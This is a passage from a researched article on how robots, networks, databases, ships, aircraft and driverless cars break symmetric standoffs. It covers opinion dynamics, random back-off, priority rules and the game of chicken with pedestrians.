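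The researchers then had a real robot cross a busy science museum 20 times, often among about ten people, and saw no freezing or collisions. For safety, the robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have been making way for the supervisor as much as for the robot.

### Forcing a choice of side

A robot that meets one person head-on in an open space has a simpler problem, because there is room on both sides and it only has to choose one. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, developed a method that makes indecision unstable. The robot's "opinion" is a number *x*, positive for passing on the left, negative for the right and zero for undecided. Its "attention" *u* rises as a person approaches. If the robot has no preferred side and the person walks straight at it, the opinion changes at the rate

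d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x* + *u* · tanh(*α* · *x*).

The first term pulls the opinion back to zero with strength *k*, and the second pushes it further in whichever direction it already leans. Near zero, tanh(*α* · *x*) is almost equal to *α* · *x*, so the rate is roughly (*α* · *u* − *k*) · *x*. While attention is below the critical value *u*\* = *k*/*α*, any leaning dies away and the robot keeps going straight. Above that value, even a tiny leaning, such as one from sensor noise, grows until the robot commits to a side. This symmetry breaking happens only when someone is near. With one experiment's settings, attention passes its critical value when an oncoming person is about 6.3 metres away.

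If the person veers to one side, another term shifts the robot's opinion towards a matching choice. In 90 head-on trials, a participant walked straight or veered left or right, while the robot preferred the left, the right or neither. When the robot's preference conflicted with the person's movement, the robot set off towards its preferred side and then switched to suit the person. When the person walked straight and the robot had no preference, it went left about as often as right.

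The mathematics guarantees that the robot picks a side, but not that it avoids a collision. The robot drove at a constant speed and could only steer, so it could not freeze by stopping. It came closest to people who walked as if unaware of it, because it then had to do all the avoiding. *Spiking Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics (S-NOD) for Agile Decision-Making* (2024) includes a simulation in which a robot using the earlier method responds too slowly to a person's sharp turn and collides within six seconds. A robot using the paper's faster-switching version passes the person at a distance of 0.96 metres.

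Cathcart and colleagues designed the method for uncrowded spaces. Picking a side does not help a robot that faces five people abreast, since neither side is free. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) extends the idea to several robots sharing a narrow corridor, but robots that all run the same method are easier to coordinate than a crowd of strangers.

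### When people do not make room

A cooperative planner drives towards gaps that people have not opened yet. If the people ahead don't make room, because they are looking at a phone or see no reason to step aside for a machine, they bear part of the risk of the planner's mistake.

Trautman answers that measurements outweigh the model's initial expectation. If a person keeps coming, the evidence that they will not give way grows as they get closer, and the robot steers around them. He reports seeing this in the cafeteria, where the cooperative planners also had fewer unsafe runs than the noncooperative one. But the robot there was slow, conspicuous and closely supervised.

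Zhu and colleagues ran a harsher test in simulation, using five planners on scenes from recorded pedestrian traffic. They first used simulated people who reacted to the robot, then replayed the original recordings, in which nobody reacted to it. SARL and CrowdAttn in the table learned to move through crowds in simulation. The direct planner heads for its goal while avoiding people's predicted positions.

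| Planner | Collisions, people react | Collisions, people ignore robot | Out of time, people ignore robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Direct planner | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| ORCA | 0% | 26% | 13% |
| CrowdAttn | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| SARL | 0% | 71% | 5% |

None of the five planners hit anyone when people reacted, so testing only with cooperative pedestrians would have made them look equally safe. The second test is a worst case because it used recorded people, who cannot dodge. Zhu and colleagues consider it realistic for small robots, which people may overlook. The direct planner had the fewest collisions but also ran out of time most often.

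Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) studied how much real people cooperate in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*. They analysed data from 80 participants at the University of Michigan and a laboratory in Toulouse. Two participants at a time carried blocks between tables in a space 3.5 metres square, while a robot drove from table to table. The researchers scored each party's contribution to avoiding collisions. The score is positive for someone who moves out of the way, zero for someone who holds their course, and negative for someone who moves towards a more direct collision.

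In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.18 towards people, and people averaged 0.02 towards the robot. In Michigan, the robot averaged 0.03 and people −0.04, so on average they did not cooperate. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the robots' size partly explains the difference, since the Toulouse robot weighed 227 kilograms and the Michigan robot 25, though the two groups of participants also differed in other ways. In Michigan, people often reached around the robot to place their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck beside the table they were using.

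In the gymnasium experiment by Vassallo and colleagues, by contrast, walkers often let a robot go first even though they were ahead. Those walkers did not know the robot and had nothing else to do, whereas Stratton's participants had a task to finish. A planner that assumes one fixed level of cooperation will be wrong in some places. One of the prediction methods in the study assumed that people would do as much avoiding as the robot. In Toulouse, its average error was 0.95 metres, about the same as for a method that assumed people would keep walking straight. In Michigan, its average error was 1.51 metres, compared with 1.15 metres for the straight-line method.

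More accurate prediction did not get more work done, either. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and reported more discomfort when it moved faster and more directly. These are correlations, and the robots never exceeded 0.3 metres per second, so the study provides little evidence about injuries. It supports a milder form of the objection, since the people around the robot took on part of the effort it saved.

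A robot can estimate during each encounter whether, and how much, the other party is cooperating. *AVOCADO* (2024) does this with opinion dynamics and leaves collision avoidance to a separate program. Researchers can also discourage planners from relying on people by simulating people who never react to the robot. The simulator in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) contains 20 such people, so a planner gains nothing by pushing through. But with 20 people in 144 square metres, the simulated space is only about a seventh as crowded as the cafeteria at its fullest. In a packed room, a robot that expects no help from anyone has the same problem as it would with the five people abreast.

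A planner can also choose a route that needs some cooperation from people and keep the robot slow enough to stop if they don't cooperate. The cafeteria robot needed about half a second to stop from its top speed, and would travel at most 15 centimetres in that time. At top speed, it took at least 20 seconds to make the 6-metre crossing, which a person could walk in about five.

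## Random back-off and its limits

Even a robot that predicts people well can meet a copy of itself at a doorway, and by the symmetry argument the two will act alike until something makes them differ. They can break the symmetry by each flipping a coin to decide whether to go. Eventually the coins will land differently, and one robot will go through while the other waits. The robots need no names, messages or agreed order for this, but they may have to flip several times, and in some rounds both will go.

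### Coin flips at the dining table

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that a program that flips coins can solve a version of the dining philosophers puzzle that no deterministic program can. In this version, the philosophers all run the same program and start in the same state. No waiter or central memory coordinates them, and each philosopher can use only the two adjacent forks.

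The symmetry argument rules out a deterministic program. If the philosophers act in turn around the table, each taking one small step per round, such as picking up a fork, they are all in the same state after every round. If one philosopher held two forks at the end of a round, all of them would, but the table has only half the forks needed for that, so nobody ever eats.

The random program works like this for a hungry philosopher:

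1. Flip a coin to choose the left or the right fork.
2. Wait until that fork is free, and pick it up.
3. If the other fork is free too, pick it up and eat.
4. If not, put the first fork down and flip again.

Lehmann and Rabin proved that if anyone is hungry, someone will later eat, with probability one. This holds even if an adversary decides who acts next and knows the result of every past flip, provided everyone keeps getting turns and the adversary can't foresee future flips. "With probability one" is slightly weaker than "always", because an endless run of unlucky flips is conceivable, though it has probability zero.

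PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for a program that checks probabilistic systems, gives a bound on how long this takes, which Lynch, Saias and Segala proved. If a hungry philosopher never waits more than one unit of time for a chance to act, someone starts eating within 13 units with a probability of at least 1/8. If nobody does, the same bound applies to the next 13 units, so the average wait is at most 104 units.

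Coin flips prevent deadlock and livelock with probability one, but they don't guarantee that every philosopher eats. Lehmann and Rabin showed that an adversary can starve all the philosophers but one. They therefore wrote a second, "courteous" program, in which philosophers also signal when they are hungry and each pair of neighbours records who ate last. A philosopher who ate more recently than a hungry neighbour leaves their shared fork alone. Every hungry philosopher then eventually eats, again with probability one.

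Both programs depend on the philosophers sitting at a round table. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) showed in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* that neither program works for every arrangement of philosophers and forks, and proposed a program that uses random priorities instead.

### Back-off on a shared cable

Engineers were already using chance to settle clashes between computers. Metcalfe and Boggs (1976), in *Ethernet*, described a network of computers, or stations, that share one cable without a central controller. A station listens first and sends its packet, a block of data, only if the cable is silent. But a signal takes time to travel, so two stations can start almost together and garble each other's packets. Each detects the collision, stops, and waits a random time before trying again. The delay in detecting the collision corresponds to the reaction time *d* in the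 timer model. Metcalfe and Boggs call the longest such delay a slot, which was 16 microseconds in their network.

They doubled the average wait after each collision, a method known as *binary exponential back-off*. The later industry standard, which IEEE's *CSMA/CD backoff* (1997) quotes, sets exact limits, and Hayes and Molle (1995), in *Solving Capture in Switched Two-Node Ethernets by Changing Only One Node*, lay out the steps:

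1. For a new packet, set the collision count *n* to zero.
2. Wait until the cable is silent, then send.
3. If the packet collides, add one to *n*. If *n* has reached 16, give up and report a failure.
4. Otherwise, pick a whole number at random from 0 to 2*ᵏ* − 1, where *k* is *n* or 10, whichever is smaller.
5. Wait that many slots and go back to step 2.

The window of possible waits thus grows from two slots to four, then eight, up to a cap of 1,024.

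Suppose two stations have just collided for the first time. Each picks a random wait of 0 or 1 slots, so the probability that they pick the same wait and collide again is 1/2. That probability falls to 1/4 after a second collision and 1/8 after a third. The chance that all three retries fail is therefore 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64. It would be 1/8 if the window had stayed at two slots. The chance that all 15 permitted retries fail is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, so two stations by themselves will practically never reach the limit.

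Stations use doubling because they do not know how many others are waiting. If *m* stations each send in a given slot with probability *p*, exactly one sends with probability *mp*(1 − *p*)*ᵐ*⁻¹, which is highest when *p* is 1/*m*. Ten stations succeed in only 1 percent of slots if each sends with probability 1/2, but in 39 percent if each sends with probability 1/10. Repeated collisions are a sign that many stations are waiting, so each station lowers its rate until the total is about right.

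The method wastes little time on a cable because a clash is short compared with a turn. Metcalfe and Boggs calculated that when two stations always have something to send, the cable carries good data 99 percent of the time with packets of 4,096 bits, but only 50 percent with packets of 48 bits, which take about one slot to send. By the same formula, a doorway that takes two seconds to pass would be in use 80 percent of the time if robots needed half a second to notice each other.

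Ethernet's method has since spread. Chakraborty and Young (2020) consider WiFi its most prominent use today. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2022), in *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates*, note that Google Drive and Amazon's cloud service AWS tell users to apply it when the service is busy.

### Delay against danger

A network designer mostly wants to save time. When two physical bodies meet, the designer also has to worry about rounds in which both move at once, because they could collide.

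Suppose that in each round, each party goes with probability *p* and otherwise waits. A round lasts long enough for each to see what the other did, say two seconds. Both go with probability *p*², and exactly one goes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which settles the encounter. Then, on average:

- the encounter takes 1 / (2*p*(1 − *p*)) rounds, and
- the number of simultaneous starts before it ends is *p*² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)), which simplifies to *p* / (2(1 − *p*)).

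If each party starts with probability *p* = 0.5 in each round, it takes an average of 2 rounds for exactly one of them to start, with 0.5 simultaneous starts along the way. If *p* is 0.1, it takes about 5.6 rounds, with 0.06 simultaneous starts. The lower setting takes nearly three times as long but produces one-ninth as many simultaneous starts. There is no reason to set *p* above 0.5, since a setting of 0.9 takes as long as 0.1 and produces 81 times as many simultaneous starts. As *p* approaches zero, simultaneous starts disappear but the delay grows without limit, and at zero neither party ever starts.

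The best setting depends on how bad a simultaneous start is. If it is as bad as *C* rounds of waiting, the average cost of an encounter is

(1 + *C* · *p*²) / (2*p*(1 − *p*)),

and this is lowest when *p* = 1 / (1 + √(1 + *C*)).

| Cost of a simultaneous start, in rounds | Best *p* | Average rounds | Average simultaneous starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.17 |
| 99 | 0.09 | 6.1 | 0.05 |
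| 9,999 | 0.01 | 51 | 0.005 |

For large *C*, the best delay grows with the square root of *C*, so making *C* a hundred times larger makes the delay about ten times longer. When two slow robots start at the same time, both brake and lose a few seconds, so *C* is small and random back-off soon lets one of them go. If a simultaneous start meant a crash, a designer might set *C* to a million. The best *p* would then be about 0.001, and the average encounter would take 501 rounds, or 17 minutes.

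In practice, two parties that start at the same time can still avoid a crash, because each can see the other and stop. Designers can therefore lower *C* instead of *p*, for example by having a machine edge forward slowly enough to stop immediately. This suits a doorway or a car park better than a junction with fast traffic.

The formula also assumes that both parties use the same *p*. If one always goes and the other always waits, the encounter ends in one round without a simultaneous start. No shared value of *p* guarantees this, so random back-off suits parties that have no agreed order.

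### What changes off the cable

Ethernet tolerates collisions because a damaged packet is only a copy, and the station can send it again. Metcalfe and Boggs promised only that packets would arrive with high probability. A station that detects a collision also jams the cable briefly so that the other stations involved notice the collision and stop sending. A robot that brakes gives no such signal to a pedestrian who is looking at a phone.

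Back-off also depends on every party following it. In response to a query, IEEE ruled that a device does not comply with the standard if its window grows by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, or if it retries at once every time. A device may wait longer than the rule requires, though this puts it at a disadvantage, but it may not wait less on average. Nobody can impose such a rule on pedestrians. In the model of rounds, someone who always goes will get past a machine with a *p* of 0.1 in the first round nine times out of ten, so the encounter usually ends quickly, but the machine nearly always gives way.

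Copies of a program may also draw correlated random numbers. Computers usually produce random numbers from a formula and a starting value called a seed. Two robots that start from the same seed and have drawn equally many numbers will pick the same "random" wait every time, so the symmetry argument applies again. Under the standard, number generators should minimise the correlation between any two stations. A fleet could fall short of this if every robot loads the same software image and restarts at the same moment. Mixing each robot's serial number or some sensor noise into its seed would prevent the problem.

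Random behaviour is harder to test because the same encounter can go differently each time. Lehmann and Rabin acknowledged that their approach conflicted with the prevailing view that reliable systems need parts with reproducible behaviour. Their proof covers every possible order of events, but engineers usually can't show that much for a robot on a pavement. To replay a near miss, engineers have to record the random draws along with the sensor data.

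People may also misread a random wait. If a robot waits one second on one occasion and six on the next, an onlooker can't tell whether it is waiting its turn, has detected them, or has broken down. Someone who takes the pause as an invitation to go first may step forward just as the robot starts moving.

### Heavy load and repeat winners

The cases so far involve only two parties at a time. Exponential back-off can break down altogether when new parties keep arriving. Aldous (1987) proved this in *Ultimate instability of exponential back-off protocol for acknowledgment-based transmission control*. In his model, new senders arrive at random, each with one message. They learn only whether their own attempts succeed, and they never give up. However low the arrival rate, the rate of successful transmissions eventually falls to zero.

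This happens because senders do not back off enough. Senders that have collided many times rarely try again, but their number grows, and so does the average number of attempts per slot. A slot is useful only if it contains exactly one attempt. If the number of attempts follows a Poisson distribution, that happens in 37 percent of slots when the average is one attempt, in 3 percent when it is five, and in 0.05 percent when it is ten.

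Aldous conjectured that no other back-off rule would fare better. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2026) proved this in *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* for every rule in which the chance of sending a message depends only on how many times it has collided. Under any such rule, the system is unstable at any arrival rate above zero, meaning that the average time it takes to clear its backlog is infinite. This includes rules under which the channel repeatedly goes almost silent for a while.

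Goldberg and Lapinskas give two reasons why Ethernet nevertheless works. Stations drop a packet after 16 collisions, and any such fixed limit makes every back-off rule stable, although the dropped packets are lost. The original Ethernet also allowed at most 1,024 stations, and each station queues its packets so that only the one at the front competes. In *A New Binary Logarithmic Arbitration Method for Ethernet* (1994), Molle quotes a textbook's claim that an overloaded network of this kind "will collapse totally", and cites measurements on 24 overloaded workstations that contradict it.

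In *Analysis of backoff protocols for multiple access channels*, Håstad, Leighton and Rogoff studied a fixed number of stations with queues and proved that binary exponential back-off is unstable if there are enough stations and packets arrive at more than half the rate the channel can carry. The system is stable at any load below full capacity under a gentler rule such as quadratic back-off, where the average wait grows with the square of the number of collisions. But when newcomers arrive without limit, as in Aldous's model, such gentler rules do even worse than exponential back-off. Goldberg and Lapinskas cite a proof by Kelly and MacPhee that only a finite number of messages ever get through under these rules.

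The right rule therefore depends on how many are competing at once. At a four-way junction, only the first car in each line competes, so there are few contenders however heavy the traffic. In a crowd at a doorway, everyone competes. Robots and drivers can also watch the doorway or junction while they wait. Aldous's senders cannot do this, but researchers have found stable methods for senders that listen all the time. His result applies better to programs that keep resending requests to a busy server and cannot see one another.

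Ethernet's rule also favours whichever station won last. Suppose two stations with long queues collide, and one then gets its packet through. The winner starts its next packet with a collision count of zero, while the loser's count stays at one. If they collide again, the winner picks from two time slots and the loser from four. The winner is then five times as likely to go first, with probability 5/8 against the loser's 1/8, and otherwise they collide once more. If the loser had already collided twice before the new collision, the winner would be 13 times as likely to go first, and after three earlier collisions, 29 times.

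Engineers call this the capture effect. In simulations by Hayes and Molle of two stations on a nearly full network, one station sent an average of 214 packets in a row before the other got a turn, and the first packet in the other's queue waited about 47 milliseconds. The waiting station eventually takes over and sends a long run of its own, so the shares even out over time. Molle compares the result to a "reverse lottery", in which most packets leave immediately and a few wait extremely long. Few computer users would notice a 47-millisecond wait, but if two lines of warehouse robots shared a narrow aisle in this way and each passage took five seconds, a run of 214 would hold up the other line for about 18 minutes.

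Molle points out that capture also reduces the time a network wastes on collisions, because the stations settle the contest once for a whole series of packets. A designer could keep some of this benefit by letting a few robots through from one side before switching to the other.

Hayes and Molle found a way to share the cable fairly by changing only one of the two stations. The modified station counts the other's collisions and retries immediately after each one, so it keeps winning. When the count reaches a set limit, the modified station stops and lets the other send for as long as its own turn lasted. This ended the capture effect in every case they simulated, but with the shortest packets, the network's maximum throughput fell from about 7 to 5 megabits per second. The method relies on exact information about the rule the other station follows, and a robot doesn't have that information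 about a person.

### Random waiting around people

People already vary their timing, so a machine paired with a person gains little by randomizing its pauses. If the machine in the timer model picked its pause at random from the same range as the person, 1 to 4 seconds, false starts would fall only from 33 to 31 percent of attempts. Two machines paired with each other gain far more, because random pauses reduce their failures from 100 to 31 percent of attempts.

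A designer could combine a fixed pause for people with a random one for machines. A fixed pause of 4.5 seconds is long enough to avoid false starts with this person, and a random extra wait of up to 4 seconds would limit false starts between two machines to 23 percent of attempts. However, the machine would be slow and would let the person go first every time.

No published trial appears to have tested random waiting between a robot and a person, so these figures come only from the model. Researchers have mostly tried other ways to break ties between robots and people. A built-in preference for one side let the robot commit quickly in the head-on trials by Cathcart and colleagues.

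*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) reports trials in which a robot adjusted its speed instead. At a doorway, it slowed down without stopping and followed the person through. At an intersection, it sped up when it detected the person slowing down. In comparison trials with the dynamic window method, the robot stopped when the person slowed down and moved again only after the person had backed away.

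## Right of way, and machines that always give way

Random back-off can take several rounds because neither party knows what the other will do, while an agreed order takes only one. If robots A and B meet at a doorway and both know that A goes first, B waits and they never start together. The order has to be based on something that differs between them, such as a number, an arrival time or a position, and both have to interpret that difference in the same way.

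### Numbered forks and timestamps

The dining philosophers can avoid deadlock without coins if someone numbers the forks from 1 to 5 and each philosopher picks up the lower-numbered fork first. Four of them then start with the fork on their left, and the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 starts with the one on the right. Anyone who holds one fork and waits for another is waiting for a higher number. Deadlock would require a circle of philosophers, each waiting for a fork the next one holds, and the numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and back to the start, which is impossible.

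Taking forks in numerical order can be slow. At worst, one philosopher eats while three others hold one fork each and the fifth holds none. The rule can also fail if one philosopher breaks it. If the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 reaches left first, all five can again end up holding one fork each. Ambiguous numbering can cause the same deadlock. Two warehouse robots with different versions of the map may each claim stretches of corridor in the order their own map gives and still block each other.

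Databases use age instead of numbered resources. A transaction is a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all, and it locks the records it is changing. Two transactions deadlock if each needs a record that the other has locked. Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis (1978), in *System Level Concurrency Control for Distributed Database Systems*, proposed giving each transaction a timestamp when it starts and described two rules for using the timestamps.

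| Rule | Older one needs a record the younger holds | Younger one needs a record the older holds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait-die | The older waits | The younger gives up and starts again |
| Wound-wait | The younger gives up and starts again | The younger waits |

Wait-die lets a transaction wait only for younger ones, and wound-wait lets it wait only for older ones, so no circle of waiting transactions can form under either rule. A transaction that restarts keeps its old timestamp, which prevents starvation because it eventually becomes the oldest and no other transaction can force it out. If it got a new timestamp with each attempt, a long transaction might never finish.

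Two transactions can start at the same time on different machines, so designers add the machine's identification number to the timestamp to break the tie. A machine whose clock runs slow will stamp its transactions too early and win more often than it should, which is unfair but does not cause deadlock. A transaction also cannot easily ignore the rule, because the database software controls the locks. Most importantly, a database can undo half-finished work. A robot can sometimes do the equivalent by backing out of a corridor, but a car halfway across a junction has few good ways to start again.

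### Four cars at a junction

At a four-way stop in the United States, the usual rule is that the first car to arrive goes first, and cars that arrive together yield to the car on their right. This settles the order for two cars that meet at right angles. It also works for three, because exactly one of them has nobody on its right. But if four cars arrive together, each has a car on its right, and drivers who follow the rule strictly will wait forever, in the circular wait that is one of the conditions for deadlock.

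The junction then looks the same to all four drivers, so by the symmetry argument no fixed rule based only on what they see can determine who goes first. A rule that uses other information, such as "the car from the north goes first", would work just as numbering the forks did. In practice, one driver waves another through or simply goes.

Arrival order can be unclear as well. If two cars stop a fifth of a second apart, both drivers may wait because each thinks the other arrived first, or both may go because each thinks they were first themselves.

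In a 2009 test, Google's self-driving car could not get through a four-way stop, according to a 2015 New York Times report reprinted by Rear View Safety as *Google's Driverless Cars Run Into Problem*. The car was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage. They did not have to challenge the car's right of way to block it, because the car would not go until they had stopped.

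Google later programmed its cars to inch forward too. This shows other drivers that the car is ready to take its turn, and the car can then check whether they are yielding. "Driving is a social game", Dmitri Dolgov, the project's principal engineer, said in Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015).

### What ships do when the other ship does not give way

The international collision regulations, which the U.S. Coast Guard publishes with the American inland rules, set a similar priority. When two power-driven ships cross paths and risk colliding, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way. Rule 16 requires this give-way ship to take "early and substantial action". Rule 17 requires the other, the stand-on ship, to keep its course and speed so that the give-way ship can plan around it. A stop-if-uncertain rule might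 make the stand-on ship slow down, which would make that planning harder.

Rule 17 also covers a give-way ship that does nothing, and changes the stand-on ship's duty in stages:

1. It must at first keep its course and speed.
2. Once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action, it may manoeuvre to avoid a collision. It should not normally turn left for a ship on its left, because a late right turn by the other ship could bring the two together.
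3. When they are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone, it must act.

The regulations also specify what a crew must do when in doubt. A crew unsure whether they are overtaking another ship must assume they are and keep clear. If they are unsure whether they are meeting another ship head-on, they must assume they are and turn to starboard. Both ships turn the same way in a head-on meeting, so neither crew has to know which ship has priority.

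The rules can still be ambiguous when one ship comes up from behind and to the right of another, at an angle close to the boundary between overtaking and crossing. The crew behind assume they are overtaking and keep clear, but the crew ahead may think the ships are crossing and keep clear too. Under Rule 8, crews should reduce this danger by making changes of course or speed large enough for the other crew to notice, rather than a series of small ones. Three ships converging on one point can also form a cycle, in which each must give way to the ship on its right and hold its course for the one on its left. In open water they have room to turn right and circle past each other, unlike four cars at a junction.

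### Opposite advice for two aircraft

Airliners carry TCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend based on the time left before another aircraft's closest approach, rather than the distance to it. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration booklet on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, an aircraft flying between 5,000 and 10,000 feet gets a warning about 40 seconds before the closest approach and advice at about 25 seconds. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 25 seconds left.

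If both aircraft climbed, the result would be as bad as if neither reacted, so the two units coordinate by radio. When one selects "climb", the other selects "descend". If both select the same direction at once, the unit in the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its selection. This rule breaks the tie without relying on chance or requiring the pilots to negotiate.

Coordination fails when a crew does not follow the advice. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they did. The crew of a cargo aircraft also descended, as their TCAS advised, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation calls this pattern a "vertical chase", in which one aircraft moves against its advice and the two stay at nearly the same height.

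Reversing the advice can end such a chase, but earlier versions of TCAS did this poorly. An improvement was proposed in 2004, after European observations of weaknesses when one aircraft does not comply (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* examined the revised logic in more than eight million simulated encounters, including some in which one pilot ignored the advice. Like Rule 17, the revision allows the system to abandon the agreed roles when the other side breaks them.

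### The game of chicken

Priority also helps a party little if it never insists on it. Game theorists study this with *chicken*, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but both do far worse if neither swerves. A pedestrian and a car at a crossing are in a similar position. The table gives illustrative payoffs for the first few seconds of an encounter, measured in seconds of lost time, with the pedestrian's first in each cell. A crash counts as 1,000 seconds.

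| | Car goes | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −1,000, −1,000 | 0, −5 |
| Pedestrian waits | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

If one party goes and the other waits, neither can do better by changing only its own choice. There are two such equilibria, and with a right of way, both parties know which one to expect. In a third equilibrium, each goes with a probability of only 0.5 percent, so both wait 99 percent of the time. Without an agreed order, the game can therefore produce much the same standstill as two cautious machines.

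Let *p* be the pedestrian's estimate of the chance that the car will go. If a crash counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds, a pedestrian who steps out loses 1,000*p* seconds on average. One who waits loses 5, so stepping out is better if *p* is below 1 in 200. If a crash counts as a million seconds, the limit falls to 1 in 200,000. If everyone knows that the car will always stop, *p* is zero, and stepping out is better however large a loss a crash counts as.

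*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses this game to argue that people will exploit cautious cars. An earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), explains why. Today, pedestrians usually yield even where they have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or not paying attention. A driverless car is always sober and attentive, and it obeys the law, so a pedestrian can cross safely as long as the car has enough distance to brake. Pedestrians also gain by acting unpredictably, since a step into the road may be enough to slow the car. Cyclists can take over a lane, and driverless cars may cut in front of each other because each can count on the other to brake.

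Millard-Ball also sees possible benefits. Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, but they could also create more pedestrian streets and move drop-off points to the edge of busy districts.

### Does a car need a threat?

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the encounter as a series of choices, because a single choice between going and waiting leaves out the approach, during which each side can watch the other. In this game, called *sequential chicken*, two players move along crossing rows of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. The game penalizes players for arriving later, and penalizes a crash by a larger, fixed amount.

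Let *v*(*y*, *x*) be the pair of payoffs that the players can expect when they are *y* and *x* squares from the crossing point. Each turn is then a small game with four possible results:

| | Second player slow | Second player fast |
|---|---|---|
| First player slow | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| First player fast | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

Fox and colleagues know the payoffs at the crossing point, so they work backwards from there to find the best strategy for every position. While the players are level, each slows down with a probability that rises as they approach but never reaches certainty. When only one slows, the other gets ahead and passes first. Because there is always a small chance that neither slows in time, they conclude that if position is the only signal, the best behaviour for both players includes some chance of a collision.

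The reason, as in the single game, is that if the car's chance of going is zero at every distance, the pedestrian's best reply is always to go fast. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) point out in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* that a perfectly safe vehicle that always yields makes no progress.

That conclusion needs a steady supply of pedestrians. Suppose people arrive at random at a rate of *λ* per second, each steps straight out, and the car needs a clear gap of *G* seconds. Its average wait is

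(exp(*λG*) − 1 − *λG*) / *λ*.

If the car needs a 5-second gap, it waits 1.5 seconds on average when one person arrives every ten seconds, 17 seconds when one arrives every two seconds, and well over two minutes when one arrives every second. Always yielding therefore causes little delay on a quiet street but amounts to starvation outside a busy station.

A car can also threaten pedestrians with something milder than a collision. Camara and colleagues mention annoying them with a horn or a jet of water. Coming uncomfortably close may also be enough, which is how Soni and Fox (2026) interpret the first test of sequential chicken with a real vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. In their experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving car that used the sequential chicken model to choose between full and half speed. For safety, the car's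 top speed was 0.2 metres per second, the participants had to take small steps, and a passenger could cut the power at any time.

Pedestrians won 57 percent of the contested moments. People were much more likely to have yielded the closer they came, roughly as the model predicts. But they behaved as if a clash were only as bad as a 3-second delay, whereas the car's program assumed 100 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of a near miss more than an injury, and trusted the passenger to intervene. The passenger made three emergency stops, and all the participants involved said they had deliberately tested whether the passenger would stop the car. The threat of a collision evidently worked less well on people who knew that someone would prevent it. The experiment included no car that always yielded, so it cannot show how much the threat helped.

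### Exploitation on real streets

Camara and colleagues report that driverless minibuses had this problem during trials lasting several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people learned that the minibuses would stop for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of them. Some pedestrians did so just for fun, while passengers were trying to get to work.

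In San Francisco in 2023, activists used the same caution to stop cars altogether. Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to the expansion of robotaxi services, placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which halted until someone removed the cone. This relied on the same asymmetry, though it was not strictly chicken because the activists were not trying to cross first. Placing a cone took a few seconds and put the activist at little risk, while the car could only wait for help.

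#### Habit, law and courtesy

Neither case shows that most people would exploit a car whenever they could. The payoff table includes only time and injury, but people also care about breaking the law, looking rude and delaying others. If a pedestrian minds these things as much as losing *s* seconds, they gain from stepping out only when 1,000*p* + *s* is less than 5. Someone who would rather lose ten seconds than push in will wait even if the car is certain to stop.

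Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes how residents of Rome cross calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate, because they know the local customs. Researchers at Warwick Business School call their theory of how people arrive at such unwritten rules "virtual bargaining". People must also recognise that a car is driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes Millard-Ball's point that they may be unable to tell while such cars are still mixed with others, and so may wait to be sure that a car has seen them.

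Vassallo and colleagues' gymnasium experiment suggests that these restraints are real, since many walkers let a robot pass although they were ahead. But the robot was unfamiliar to them and never gave way. In La Rochelle and Trikala, people changed their behaviour once they knew the minibus, so a short trial with newcomers may make an always-yielding machine look more workable than it is. A few people who ignore custom can also hold up a vehicle that everyone else treats politely.

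### Robots that ask to go first

A machine can claim priority by asking for it, without threatening anyone. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) tested this online with 335 participants. They watched first-person videos and were asked to imagine coming home in a hurry with heavy shopping and meeting a delivery robot at a lift with room for only one of them. Anyone who let the robot go first then had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen.

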